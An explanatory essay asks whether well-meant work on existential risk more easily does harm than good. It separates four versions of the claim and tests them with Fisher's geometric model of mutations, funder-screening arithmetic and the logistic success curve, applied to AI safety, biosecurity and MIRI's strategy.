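# Is It Easier to Do Harm Than Good When Working on Existential Risk?

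## What does it mean to say that harm is easier than good?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible, but Bostrom did not count it because humanity could eventually recover. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, lists outcomes short of extinction that do count: a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

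Researchers, charities and governments try to lower these risks. They track asteroids, negotiate limits on nuclear arsenals, prepare for pandemics and study how to keep advanced AI systems under control. Some people in the field, and some of its critics, suspect that these well-meant efforts do harm more easily than good. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that the methods scholars now use to study existential risk are inadequate to the task and might even increase harm. In the later book version, they charged the field with a high level of "response risk", the danger that comes from the response to a threat. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, said that he has to live with the possibility that his ultimate impact will be negative. He said this in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to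 make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, where he also called AI safety a great cause to work in. His worry differs from the critics' complaint, and testing the suspicion first requires splitting it into claims that could be true or false separately.

### Harm compared with what?

Here, an intervention is any project, policy, publication or piece of research intended to lower an existential risk. Its harm or benefit is the difference between what happens and the counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened without it. An intervention has a positive sign if its total effect, compared with the baseline, is good, and a negative sign if it is bad. It backfires if it raises the risk it was meant to lower. An intervention can have a negative sign without backfiring. For example, a programme might lower the risk of a pandemic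 but raise the risk of a war by more.

Some harms are very hard to see because they depend on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a first-year medical student finds an injured pedestrian, says he knows first aid, and starts helping. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance decides not to, because someone has taken charge. Onlookers see the student helping, but the patient gets worse care than an experienced doctor would have given. (The overall effect is less clear, since the ambulance is now free for someone who may need it more.) The same thing can happen in research. In *AMA*, a 2021 online question-and-answer session, a questioner asked the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano to imagine that his work had turned out to be bad for the long-term future. The first possibility he gave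 was that he had crowded out people who would have done it better.

Whether an action counts as harmful also depends on whether we judge it by how it turned out (ex post) or by what a sensible person could have expected beforehand (ex ante). Greaves imagines that she helps somebody across the road and that, through a chain of accidents affecting which people are later born, this leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. Her help was disastrous ex post but harmless ex ante, because declining to help could just as easily have started a chain of the same kind. Ex ante judgements usually rely on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

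All of this assumes that human survival is good, so that lowering the risk of extinction counts as a benefit. Some philosophers dispute that, but they object to the aim of the work. This report examines the suspicion that people who share that aim end up raising the risk.

### Four claims under one name

"Harm is easier than good" can mean any of the following:

1. More of the available actions do harm than do good (the frequency claim).
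2. The harms are larger than the benefits (the magnitude claim).
3. Doing harm takes less skill or effort than doing good (the effort claim).
4. A typical well-meant action has negative expected value (the expectation claim).

Only the expectation claim is a reason not to do the work. People often argue for it by establishing one of the other three claims, but it doesn't follow from any of them. Suppose, for example, that someone funds ten projects, and each project's score is how much it lowers or raises the risk, in some fixed unit.

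| The ten projects | Do more of them harm than help? | Are the harms larger than the benefits? | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven lose 1 each, three gain 5 each | Yes | No | (15 − 7) ÷ 10 = +0.8 |
| Nine gain 1 each, one loses 20 | No | Yes | (9 − 20) ÷ 10 = −1.1 |
| Nine gain 1 each, one loses 5 | No | Yes | (9 − 5) ÷ 10 = +0.4 |

A funder who paid for the seven losers and the three winners would have been right to fund all ten, even though most of them did harm. The funder whose one bad project lost 20 might have seen a long run of successes first, with no warning of the loss. Let *p* be the chance that an intervention does good and *B* the average size of the good, and let *q* be the chance that it does harm and *H* the average size of the harm. The expected value is *pB* − *qH*. The frequency claim is that *q* exceeds *p*, and the magnitude claim is that *H* exceeds *B*. If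 both hold, the expectation claim, that *qH* exceeds *pB*, follows. If only one holds, the expectation claim may be true or false, depending on the sizes of the differences.

In *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea argue that rare, very large harms deserve serious attention. Effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, commonly believe that the best interventions do orders of magnitude more good than average ones, so the distribution of results has a heavy right tail. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the usual reasons for believing this also support a heavy left tail, in which a few interventions do orders of magnitude more harm than ordinary failures. A whole class of interventions could therefore be bad on balance even if almost every example of it were good. They contrast this with the philosopher William MacAskill's earlier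 suggestion that one can approximate the value of a class by the value of its best member.

One of the paper's arguments returns to the medical student. Anyone who takes up a large goal has some chance of displacing somebody more competent who would have reached it, and in that case the failure does as much harm as success would have done good. This seems right, and it undermines the assumption that the worst a project can do is nothing. But it makes *H* equal to *B*, so it shows that both tails are heavy without showing that the left one is heavier. The sign of the expected value then depends only on how often harm and benefit occur, which the argument leaves open.

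Karnofsky's worry is about how often work does harm rather than good. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, suggested that well-defined AI safety projects might now have 60/40 odds of helping rather than hurting over the next few decades, though he thought it far more likely that any given piece of work would make no difference. Over billions of years, Wiblin found 51/49 more realistic. Karnofsky thought even that was too generous and put the chance of doing good barely above one half. This is partly because nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, while in AI, whatever you are trying to do, some coalition is trying to do the opposite. The larger reason is the long time horizon. He said the odds for a malaria net would also be close to even if you judged it by its effects on all future generations.

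A bet can be good even when the odds are nearly even. If the possible benefit and the possible harm both have size *S*, odds of 51 to 49 give an expected value of 0.02*S*, which is a great deal when *S* is the future of humanity. So Karnofsky can consistently hold that the work is high-impact and that he may well be doing harm. But at these odds, the expected value turns negative if the harms are, on average, a little over 4 per cent larger than the benefits, and nobody can measure either that precisely.

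The forum post *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* is somewhat more optimistic about the field as a whole, and very tentatively puts the chance that AI safety work has been good on balance so far at about 60 per cent. Anthony DiGiovanni, introducing a collection of such remarks in *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can weigh the upsides against the backfire effects precisely enough to call an intervention positive or negative without making an arbitrary choice. His doubt differs from all four claims because, if he is right, nobody can say that harm is easier than good.

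The claim about effort has to be treated separately because the formula does not include effort. Suppose that a year of careful work gains 10 and that one careless afternoon can lose 100. Harm is then easier than good by any ordinary measure. Yet if everyone does the careful work, the average result is +10, and it drops below zero only when more than one person in eleven has the careless afternoon instead. We can infer little about well-meaning people from how easily a saboteur could do damage until we know how often they do such damage by accident.

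Christiano thinks that well-intentioned people seldom do harm on a large scale. He grants that perhaps half of their actions turn out to make the world worse through butterfly effects, but he doubts that people change the world hugely without trying to, because large changes usually take quite a bit of effort. When someone is seriously trying to do good, he thinks the possibility that the work won't matter is far more important than the possibility that it will do net harm. He makes an exception for biosecurity, where it "honestly does seem asymmetrically easier to make things worse", and he expects the numbers to differ for people who seek political power or try to undermine others' plans. For AI, policy and gathering knowledge, he rarely finds the predicted harms large enough to matter. Daniel Filan replied that trying to build artificial intelligence was itself the sort of thing a well-intentioned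 person would do, and that it had a serious chance of being very bad for the world. This is a good reply, although the people who built AI put in decades of effort, so they were hardly changing the world by accident. Neither Christiano nor Filan offered data, but their exchange suggests that the claim that harm takes less effort than good may hold in one part of the field and fail in another, so a single verdict on "existential risk work" could be wrong about most of it.

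### Why some fields break more easily

The best-known warning to people entering the field is the 80,000 Hours article with the medical student. Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel first published it on 16 October 2018, according to the reading list in the EA Forum's *Accidental harm*, and 80,000 Hours has since revised it. The article starts from a point that is awkward for 80,000 Hours, which tells people to work on important, neglected problems and to gain influence over them. Mistakes do more harm when the problem is important, when few people work on it, and when the person making them has influence. 80,000 Hours' 2018 announcement, *New article*, explained that someone among the first to take up a neglected problem has a disproportionate effect on its reputation, on who else joins, and on early decisions that later workers may find hard to undo.

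Importance, neglect and influence raise the possible benefits of work as well as the possible harms, so by themselves they don't make harm easier than good. An early worker on a neglected problem, for example, can also give it a good reputation and a sound direction. But these factors do mean that the worst outcome is more than wasted time. An unpublishable novel wastes only its author's time, whereas an ambitious project in a delicate area can leave everyone else's work worse off. 80,000 Hours states the magnitude claim as a possibility, concluding that the potential for negative impact can be as big as the potential for positive impact, or bigger.

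The tilt towards harm appears in what 80,000 Hours calls fragile fields, those that mistakes can easily set back. It expects unintended consequences to concentrate under six conditions: (1) the field is new and has no reputation or direction yet; (2) feedback is poor, so people cannot tell whether they are succeeding; (3) there is no expert consensus, and outsiders judge the problem by the people involved in it; (4) an opposing group could use one person's mistake to discredit everybody; (5) uncovering or spreading sensitive information can do damage; or (6) things are already going unexpectedly well, so a random shock is more likely to make them worse.

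These conditions support different claims. Newness, like neglect, mostly raises the stakes. Poor feedback makes harm more frequent, because people keep making mistakes they cannot see. Hostile onlookers, and outsiders who judge a cause by its advocates, mean that one person's failure can hurt many others. Sensitive information is the clearest case for the claim that harm takes less effort than good. A newcomer who learns that some technology could serve as a weapon might raise the alarm so that politicians will act, and in doing so alert people who would use it. If several well-meaning people hold such information and each acts on personal judgement, the one most optimistic about spreading it decides for all of them, which is known as the unilateralist's curse. The argument from random shocks reverses wherever things are going unexpectedly badly, and Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of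 AI "pretty close to a 0" on a scale of 0 to 10.

By these standards, 80,000 Hours considers global health a relatively safe area. The field is very large, its legitimacy is generally accepted, its reputation is settled, and workers can often measure their success. 80,000 Hours considers reducing extinction risk generally riskier, and says that policy and strategy for transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society drastically) may be the riskiest work it recommends. People dispute whether the problem is legitimate, the field has not yet established a reputation, workers can hardly measure their success, and much of the work is coordinating groups whose interests conflict. "Riskier" here means more likely to do unintended damage, not that the average project does more harm than good, and 80,000 Hours still recommends the work.

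The examples behind the ranking come mostly from other fields. Ignaz Semmelweis found in 1847 that doctors could save patients' lives by washing their hands, but he fell out with his colleagues and his hospital dropped the practice. Thousands of people died over the following decades as a result. 80,000 Hours itself sought easy publicity in its early days by promoting "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the salary. After years of corrections, the public still thinks this is its main advice. The organisation reports that most of its other early mistakes only slowed it down and did the movement no permanent damage. These cases show that well-meaning people can set back their own cause, but they don't show how often this happens, and none of them involves somebody raising the risk of human extinction.

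One of the organisation's biggest concerns about its article is that it will discourage people from starting valuable projects. It expects cautious readers to take the warning most seriously, though they need it least. The average project would get worse if these readers withdrew while reckless people carried on.

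## Are there more ways to damage a system than to improve it?

We might estimate how often well-meant work does harm from a general argument, without counting cases like that of Semmelweis. The argument is that few of the possible arrangements of a set of parts work, so most changes to something that works will make it worse. If this is true of the treaties, laboratories, habits and institutions that protect humanity from catastrophe, good intentions may not help much.

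*Caenorhabditis elegans behavioral genetics*, an article on the genetics of behaviour in a small worm, compares an animal's behaviour to a machine with interlocking gears, which breaks if you change one gear without changing the gears it connects to. For example, an animal whose food supply becomes unreliable ought to eat more when it can and store the surplus as fat. But a bigger appetite achieves little unless the animal also makes more digestive enzymes, reproduces more slowly, and draws on the fat at the right time.

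### Fisher's geometric model

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher gave the argument an exact form in 1930. He described an organism by *n* traits and supposed that each trait had one best value. The organism is then a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and the best combination of values, the optimum, is another point. The distance between them, *z*, measures how badly the organism fits its surroundings. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, and it helps if the organism lands closer to the optimum. When *n* is large, the chance of this is about

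1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*z*)

where Φ(*x*) is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a normally distributed quantity lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give the same result in modern notation.

The formula follows from Pythagoras. Let *c* be the distance that the step covers in the direction of the optimum. The rest of the step goes sideways, so the new squared distance is *z*² − 2*zc* + *r*², and the step helps only if *c* is greater than *r*²/(2*z*). In a space with many dimensions, nearly every direction is nearly sideways, and *c* is roughly normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of only *r*/√*n*. To help, a step must therefore have a *c* more than *r*√*n*/(2*z*) standard deviations above the mean. According to *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes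 under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014), even beneficial mutations in complex organisms point mostly at right angles to the optimum, and they cause small changes in many other traits as a side effect.

Suppose that *n* = 100 and *r* = 0.2. A typical step then moves 0.02 forwards or backwards. At *z* = 1, moving sideways also loses 0.02 of progress, so the step helps only if its forward movement is more than one standard deviation above average, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. In three dimensions, the same step from the same distance would help 45 per cent of the time.

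| Distance from the optimum (*z*) | Chance that a random change helps | Total harm for each unit of total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 236 |
| 1 | 16% | 13 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.9 |

The last column gives the ratio of the total loss from harmful changes to the total gain from helpful ones, over many random changes, if the loss grows with the square of the distance. Fisher calculated the ratios of 13 and 236 himself. At *z* = 1, harmful changes are about five times as common as helpful ones and, on average, about two and a half times as large. So for blind changes to something that already works, the frequency and magnitude claims are both true, and the expectation claim follows.

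Small changes do better because halving *r* halves the typical progress towards the optimum but quarters the distance lost by moving sideways. At *z* = 1, a step of 0.02 instead of 0.2 has a 46 per cent chance of helping. The chance never exceeds one half, because half of all directions lead away from the optimum, and some steps that start towards it go past it and end up farther away. Fisher compared this to a microscope in good focus. Knocking the lenses about will almost certainly spoil the image, but an alteration much smaller than the maker's own finest adjustments has nearly an even chance of sharpening it.

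Small steps also gain less, which weakens the case for keeping interventions small. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi et al., 2019) describes how the geneticist Motoo Kimura corrected Fisher by pointing out that the smallest helpful mutations tend to disappear by chance before they can spread, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation. H. Allen Orr later found that adaptation in Fisher's model typically takes a few large steps and many smaller ones, with the expected size shrinking by a constant proportion each time. By analogy, a project small enough to avoid backfiring may also achieve too little to matter, and caution about size makes most sense where a system already works well.

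The table might suggest that blind changes become nearly harmless far from the optimum. They do become less lopsided, but their average effect stays the same. If value falls with half the squared distance, the average effect of a random change is −*r*²/2 at every distance, a result that *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses in a version of Fisher's model for organisms made of separate parts. Only the spread around that average grows with distance, and a wide spread is valuable to somebody who can keep the good changes and discard the bad ones. (The shape of the loss matters here. If value follows a bell curve, which is nearly flat far from the optimum, the average small change does good once you are far enough out, because there is little left to lose.)

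### When things are going unusually well

Max Dalton reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in a 2018 talk to effective altruists. He thought effective altruism was doing unusually well for a social movement, so a random change was more likely to bring it closer to average than to improve it. 80,000 Hours counts unexpected success as a sign of a fragile field for the same reason. Effective altruism later suffered what 80,000 Hours calls a huge setback to its reputation, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and prosecutors charged its chief executive, who had said he was earning to give, with fraud. But fraud is hardly a random change, and one case can't confirm a statistical tendency.

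The argument relies on regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, because extreme results are usually partly due to luck. But a movement on a lucky streak will probably decline even if nobody does anything, and that decline is part of the counterfactual baseline. A project does harm only if it makes the decline earlier or larger.

The argument works only if a shock partly reshuffles the field. Say it moves the field a fifth of the way from its present state to an ordinary one. If an ordinary field scores 5, a field that scores 8 would drop to 7.4, and one that scores 2 would rise to 2.6. So when a field is doing unusually badly, a random shock is more likely to help than to hurt.

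In Fisher's model, by contrast, a small random mutation always has less than a one-half chance of improving things, however bad the starting point. This is because a mutation can go in any direction from the present state, while a reshuffle moves the field towards something typical. Replacing the unusually bad head of an agency with an ordinary one is a reshuffle, but inserting an arbitrary clause into a long treaty is more like a mutation.

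It is hard to say whether our situation with existential risk is better or worse than usual. We can't compare ourselves with other civilisations that have nuclear weapons, so nobody knows whether eight decades without a nuclear war is typical or very lucky. Karnofsky rates the handling of AI very low, but he was comparing humanity with what it ought to do, and a field can fall far short of that standard while still doing better than usual. His rating therefore doesn't show that shocks to the field would help.

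### People choose what they change

The main reply to both arguments is that people don't pick their projects at random. In Fisher's model, a little knowledge is enough to overturn the result. With *n* = 100, *r* = 0.2 and *z* = 1, as before, a blind change helps 16 per cent of the time. If somebody instead aims the change, but is nearly 80 degrees off target, it moves the system towards the optimum by an average of only a fifth of its length, and the rest is as random as before. The average progress is then 0.04. Since a change of this size needs more than 0.02 to help, the chance of helping rises to about 84 per cent.

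A bias in the wrong direction has just as large an effect. If the average change leads away from the optimum by a tenth of its length, the chance of helping falls to about 2 per cent. So we cannot tell from the geometry whether well-meant work does harm unless we also know whether people judge projects better than chance, slightly worse than chance, or no differently from chance.

It also helps to know where a fault lies, even without knowing how to fix it, because you can then leave everything else alone. This may be the most common kind of expertise. Suppose ten of the hundred traits account for the whole distance from the optimum and the other ninety are already right. Random changes to those ten alone succeed about 38 per cent of the time instead of 16.

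Another way to model choice is as a screen. Suppose a funder assesses a thousand candidate projects, of which 160 are good and 840 bad, and judges 80 per cent of each kind correctly. The funder passes 128 good projects and 168 bad ones, so about 43 per cent of approved projects are good. If 400 of the thousand had been good, the same funder would pass 320 good projects and 120 bad ones, and about 73 per cent of approved projects would be good.

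Although the funder in this example is fairly competent, whether most of the funded projects do good or harm depends on the quality of the candidates. In general, a screen that is equally accurate on good and bad projects selects mostly good ones only if its accuracy is higher than the share of bad projects among the candidates. If 16 per cent of the candidates are good, the screen must be more than 84 per cent accurate.

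A funder whose projects are mostly good can still do net harm if the harms are larger than the benefits. If the candidates were random changes at *z* = 1, with 13 units of harm for each unit of benefit, the funder would need to be right about 93 per cent of the time to break even. At *z* = 4, about 65 per cent would be enough. These figures hold only if the funder misses large harms as often as small ones. A funder who reliably caught the largest harms could break even with much lower accuracy.

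Funders can also ask for a second opinion. If another reviewer, equally accurate but making independent mistakes, assessed the 296 projects that passed, the share of good projects among those approved would rise from 43 to about 75 per cent, though another 26 good projects would be rejected. A second review adds much less when both reviewers have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

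80,000 Hours gives another example of regression to the mean: the best-looking options are typically closer to average than they seem. An option can look unusually good because it is good or because the person assessing it made an unusually large error. How much this matters for screening depends on the value of the average candidate. Suppose half of the variation in a funder's estimates reflects real differences between projects and half is error. A project estimated at +0.5 then has an expected value of +0.25 if the average candidate is worth 0, but −0.25 if the average candidate is worth −1. In the second case, the funder should fund a project only if its estimate is above +1.

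Given this reply, the argument from rare arrangements holds only in a weaker form. It cannot show that chosen projects do harm on average, but it can indicate the odds of harm before screening, which screening then has to overcome. Even those odds may be too pessimistic, because people propose projects that they already have some reason to think will work.

Evolution shows that bad starting odds need not lead to bad results. Harmful mutations are more common than helpful ones, yet organisms adapt because natural selection preserves the helpful ones. But this depends on trial and error. A harmful mutation first appears in a single organism and usually dies out with that organism's descendants. A hospital can similarly try a new procedure on one ward. Nobody can try a new nuclear strategy on a spare copy of the world, so people have to rely largely on foresight to tell good strategies from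 bad ones.

### How near is the world to an optimum?

Laboratory work supports the idea that the odds depend on the starting point. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, bred populations of a virus that infects bacteria, some with high fitness and some with low, and compared parents with randomly chosen mutated offspring. Their best estimate for the share of helpful mutations was zero in all three high-fitness populations and 16 per cent across the three low-fitness ones, which matches the worked example only by coincidence. The typical size of a mutation's effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. The evidence for helpful mutations was statistically significant in only two of the three low-fitness populations, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

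Researchers have found similar but less neat patterns elsewhere. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* studied bacteria that started with various defects in their protein-making machinery, and found that populations with lower initial fitness later acquired more mutations in that machinery. In *Scaling the fitness effects of mutations*, Stearns, Zhou and Fenster (2025) planted mutated thale cress in a Maryland field and found substantial shares of helpful mutations both in a strain that suited the site and in one that did not. The average effect was higher in the poorly suited strain. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* found that the average effect of mutations became worse as the yeast adapted, but only in one of two environments.

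Organisms can get close to an optimum because natural selection has weeded out failures over many generations. But no earlier human extinction has weeded out bad defences against extinction, and people learn from a near miss only if they notice it and agree on what went wrong. According to 80,000 Hours, few people even try to tackle the world's most pressing problems. With so little trial and error and so little effort, it would be surprising if people had already found most of the improvements. For young fields such as AI safety, *z* = 4 seems a better guess than *z* = 0.5, although these numbers only illustrate that such fields are probably further from the optimum, and nobody has measured how far.

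This argument is less convincing for older arrangements. Skilled people have spent decades adjusting the procedures that keep nuclear powers from misreading one another, so a newcomer with a clever change should expect to break something. A weak defence can also depend on strong institutions. A country may be badly prepared for a pandemic but have a public that trusts its doctors, and a clumsy campaign for better preparation could damage that trust. The risk of harm therefore depends on how much room for improvement there is in everything the intervention affects, not just in the defence it targets.

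### What the biological model leaves out

Fisher assumed that each mutation could affect every trait. Biologists have heavily criticised this assumption, according to *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* (Yıldırım and James, 2026). Some studies find that most mutations affect only a few traits, and even a mutation with many effects may behave as if there were few dimensions when those effects are correlated. When Yıldırım and James judged complexity gene by gene in their own data on mice, fruit flies and yeast, comparisons between species fitted Fisher's predictions less consistently than comparisons between genes.

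For interventions, this means that *n* should count only the things a project affects, however complex the rest of the world is. A stockpile of protective masks affects fairly few things, while a campaign to change how governments think about a new weapon affects many, including some the campaigners don't know about. If *n* is 10 rather than 100, a random change at *z* = 1 helps 38 per cent of the time, as it did for the person who knew which ten traits to alter.

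Complexity has a second effect, which works against the argument. Yıldırım and James point out that complex organisms tend to have smaller populations, in which harmful mutations build up by chance. This should leave them farther from their optimum, so a larger share of new mutations should help them. A complicated society may likewise be hard to improve blindly and, for that same reason, badly arranged to begin with, so its complexity alone doesn't show that most changes do harm.

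*The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* states that the model also assumes a single optimum and that each mutation always moves the organism by the same amount in the same direction. Even then, the value of a mutation can depend on which others are present. Two mutations that each help may together overshoot the optimum, as Hwang and colleagues note, and two that each do harm may help in combination. Suppose a government requires laboratories to report their accidents. If it punishes those that report, they may hide their accidents. If it offers immunity without requiring reports, they may become careless. Requiring reports and offering immunity together could make everyone safer. Somebody who judged the two measures separately would reject both, and counting the single changes that do harm would miss the improvement.

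The optimum in Fisher's original model stays where it is. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* (Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp, 2014) studies what happens when it moves because the environment is changing. A drug, for example, can suddenly leave a virus poorly adapted. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* compares influenza populations with and without oseltamivir, and the average helpful mutation gave a larger advantage with the drug (a selection coefficient of 0.026, against 0.016 without it). New weapons and technologies can also leave human institutions poorly adapted. Rules that were adequate before anyone could engineer a pathogen may now be far from what is needed, even though nobody has changed them. If so, a larger share of the possible changes to them would now be improvements.

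## Does the answer depend on how likely catastrophe already is?

A blind change is more likely to do damage when a system is already close to its best state. Probabilities also have a best state, because they cannot rise above 100 per cent. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, the best possible intervention adds 10 percentage points and the worst takes away 90. This is true even if luck played no part in reaching 90 per cent, so the argument is separate from regression to the mean. It seems to support the magnitude claim, that harms are larger than benefits. For example, humanity is so likely to survive the threat from asteroids over the next century that even a perfect defence would add almost nothing, and one serious side effect could outweigh that benefit.

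But having more room to move the chance of survival in one direction doesn't necessarily make it easier to move that way. Hardly any project could change the chance enough to bring it near 0 or 100 per cent. A project that can shift it by 0.01 percentage points has enough room in both directions, whether the chance is 90 per cent or 10 per cent.

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers how much could be gained by preventing catastrophe and by improving the future, and treats the difficulty of each as a separate question. He thinks humanity has a more than 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, but expects its future, if it survives, to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 per cent, removing all the remaining risk would gain 2 per cent of the best feasible value (20 per cent of 10 per cent), while making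 the future as good as possible would gain 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. MacAskill doesn't conclude that work on the quality of the future is 36 times better, because he suspects that progress there is harder. A supplement to his essay, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), offers a guess of 10 to 100 times harder, which could cancel the whole advantage.

### The logistic success curve

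To compare harms with benefits, we need some rule for how far a given push moves the probability. One candidate is the logistic success curve, on which effort shifts the log-odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the log-odds *L* are

*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so that *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

The probability plotted against *L* is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The scale stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) points out that this helps when a small difference between two probabilities is very important. For example, raising the probability of avoiding catastrophe from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds only 0.9 percentage points but removes nine tenths of the remaining risk.

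Suppose humanity survives if its defences exceed some unknown threshold, and our uncertainty about that threshold follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has slightly fatter tails. Each unit of improvement in the defences then adds the same amount to the log-odds of survival. An improvement matters most when the defences are about as good as they need to be, because it is then most likely to carry them over the threshold. Other distributions would give somewhat different figures, and nobody has measured which one is right.

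An early statement of the idea appears in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), an invented dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. An investor in a drone company with hopeless security asks an expert to raise its chance of success from 0 to 10 per cent. The expert replies that tactful advice might improve the odds against it from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, which still rounds to a 0.0 per cent chance of success. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a project's chance from 15 to 47 per cent, and the expert agrees that such a project could be worth the effort.

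Now take an intervention that moves the log-odds by one unit, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7.

| Chance of survival at the start | After one unit up | After one unit down | Gain in points | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.2% | 3.9% | 13.2 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 76.8% | 6.1 | 13.2 |

If the chance of avoiding catastrophe starts at 90 per cent, a push towards catastrophe does more than twice as much harm as an equally strong push away from it does good. If the chance starts at 10 per cent, the benefit is more than twice the harm, and at 50 per cent the two are equal.

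Small pushes are much more even. From 90 per cent, a push of 0.1 gains 0.86 points or loses 0.94, and a push of 0.01 gains or loses about 0.09, with a difference of less than 1 per cent between the two. A push of three units, on the other hand, gains 9.4 points or loses 59. In general, if an intervention multiplies or divides the odds by *k*, the ratio of the loss to the gain is

(1 − *p* + *pk*) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*k*)

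This ratio is close to 1 when *k* is close to 1, and it approaches *p*/(1 − *p*) as *k* grows. At 90 per cent survival the limit is 9, because the chance of survival can fall by 90 percentage points but rise by only 10. The simple bound therefore gives the right ratio only for enormous pushes, which a single researcher or small charity is very unlikely to make.

For such people, the starting probability has almost no effect on whether harm outweighs benefit. A push of 0.01 from 90 per cent breaks even if it goes the right way 50.2 per cent of the time, so the 51/49 odds that Wiblin put to Karnofsky would be enough. A push of 0.1 has to go the right way 52 per cent of the time, so 51/49 odds would not be enough.

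Small projects can still have a large combined effect if they share a mistake. If a hundred projects each shift the log-odds by 0.01, and all of them do harm because they rest on the same false assumption, together they lower the log-odds by 1. If each project is instead equally likely to help or hurt, independently of the others, their combined effect is typically only about 0.1 in either direction.

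All of these figures assume that upward and downward pushes are equally strong in log-odds. The curve shows how much a given push changes the probability, but not whether people push down more often, or harder, than they push up.

### When a gamble pays

A project might have an even chance of raising or lowering the log-odds of survival by one unit. If the chance of survival starts at 90 per cent, the project lowers it to 86.4 per cent on average, a loss of 3.6 points. If it starts at 10 per cent, the project raises it by 3.6 points on average. To break even, the project would have to succeed 68 per cent of the time in the first case but only 32 per cent in the second. High-variance projects like this one therefore do harm on average when survival is likely and good when it is unlikely.

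A football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for the same reason. It will probably concede again, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

This means that two people can agree on everything else about a project but disagree about whether it does more good than harm, because one of them thinks catastrophe is likely and the other doesn't. A commenter on the forum post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* objected that forecasts of the probability of catastrophe are critical for determining whether interventions do good or harm. The commenter's example was whether to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), which depends on how the danger of an accident compares with the danger of somebody else misusing the technology.

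People who think catastrophe is probable have used this reasoning to defend bold action. They usually call it "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Ladish explains in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that a player who is far behind will almost always lose by trying to limit the damage. The player should instead work out which future draws would make a win possible and plan for one of them, even if it is improbable. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* applies the phrase to MIRI's campaign to stop AGI research altogether. According to the post, MIRI puts the chance of catastrophe at about 99 per cent and knows the campaign will probably fail, but regards it as the least hopeless option. From a 1 per cent chance of survival, moving up one unit adds 1.7 percentage points, while moving down one unit subtracts 0.6.

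*AI Safety via Luck* defends high-variance research by arguing that we should plan for worlds in which the current directions fail. Its examples of luck include Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays, when he noticed an unexpected glow from a cathode ray tube, and the microwave oven, which Percy Spencer invented after a chocolate bar melted in his pocket. These are poor examples of a desperate gamble, because if Röntgen had found nothing, he would just have wasted some time in his laboratory. Research that usually fails harmlessly and occasionally succeeds is worth doing at any level of risk, so nobody needs a pessimistic forecast to justify it. The curve matters for projects that could make things much worse.

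### Objections to playing to your outs

The premise that catastrophe is already very likely is open to dispute. *Success without dignity* argues that with AI, danger is likely by default but not assured. The post on MIRI's strategy notes that almost everyone else disagrees with putting the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. If the pessimists are wrong and the chance of survival is really 90 per cent, an even gamble of one unit lowers that chance, on average, by as much as they expected the gamble to raise it.

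The gamble can be a mistake even when the present position is bad, if there is still time to improve it by ordinary work. Suppose that humanity would have a 10 per cent chance of survival if everyone stopped working on the problem today, but that steady work over the coming years will add four units of log-odds, raising the chance to 86 per cent. A gamble that is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, followed by the same steady work, leads to a chance of either 94 or 69 per cent, which averages 82 per cent. The gamble seems to gain 3.6 points when measured from 10 per cent, but it actually loses about 4. The right starting point is the counterfactual baseline, which includes what other people are going to do, and anyone who looks only at how bad things are now will gamble too much.

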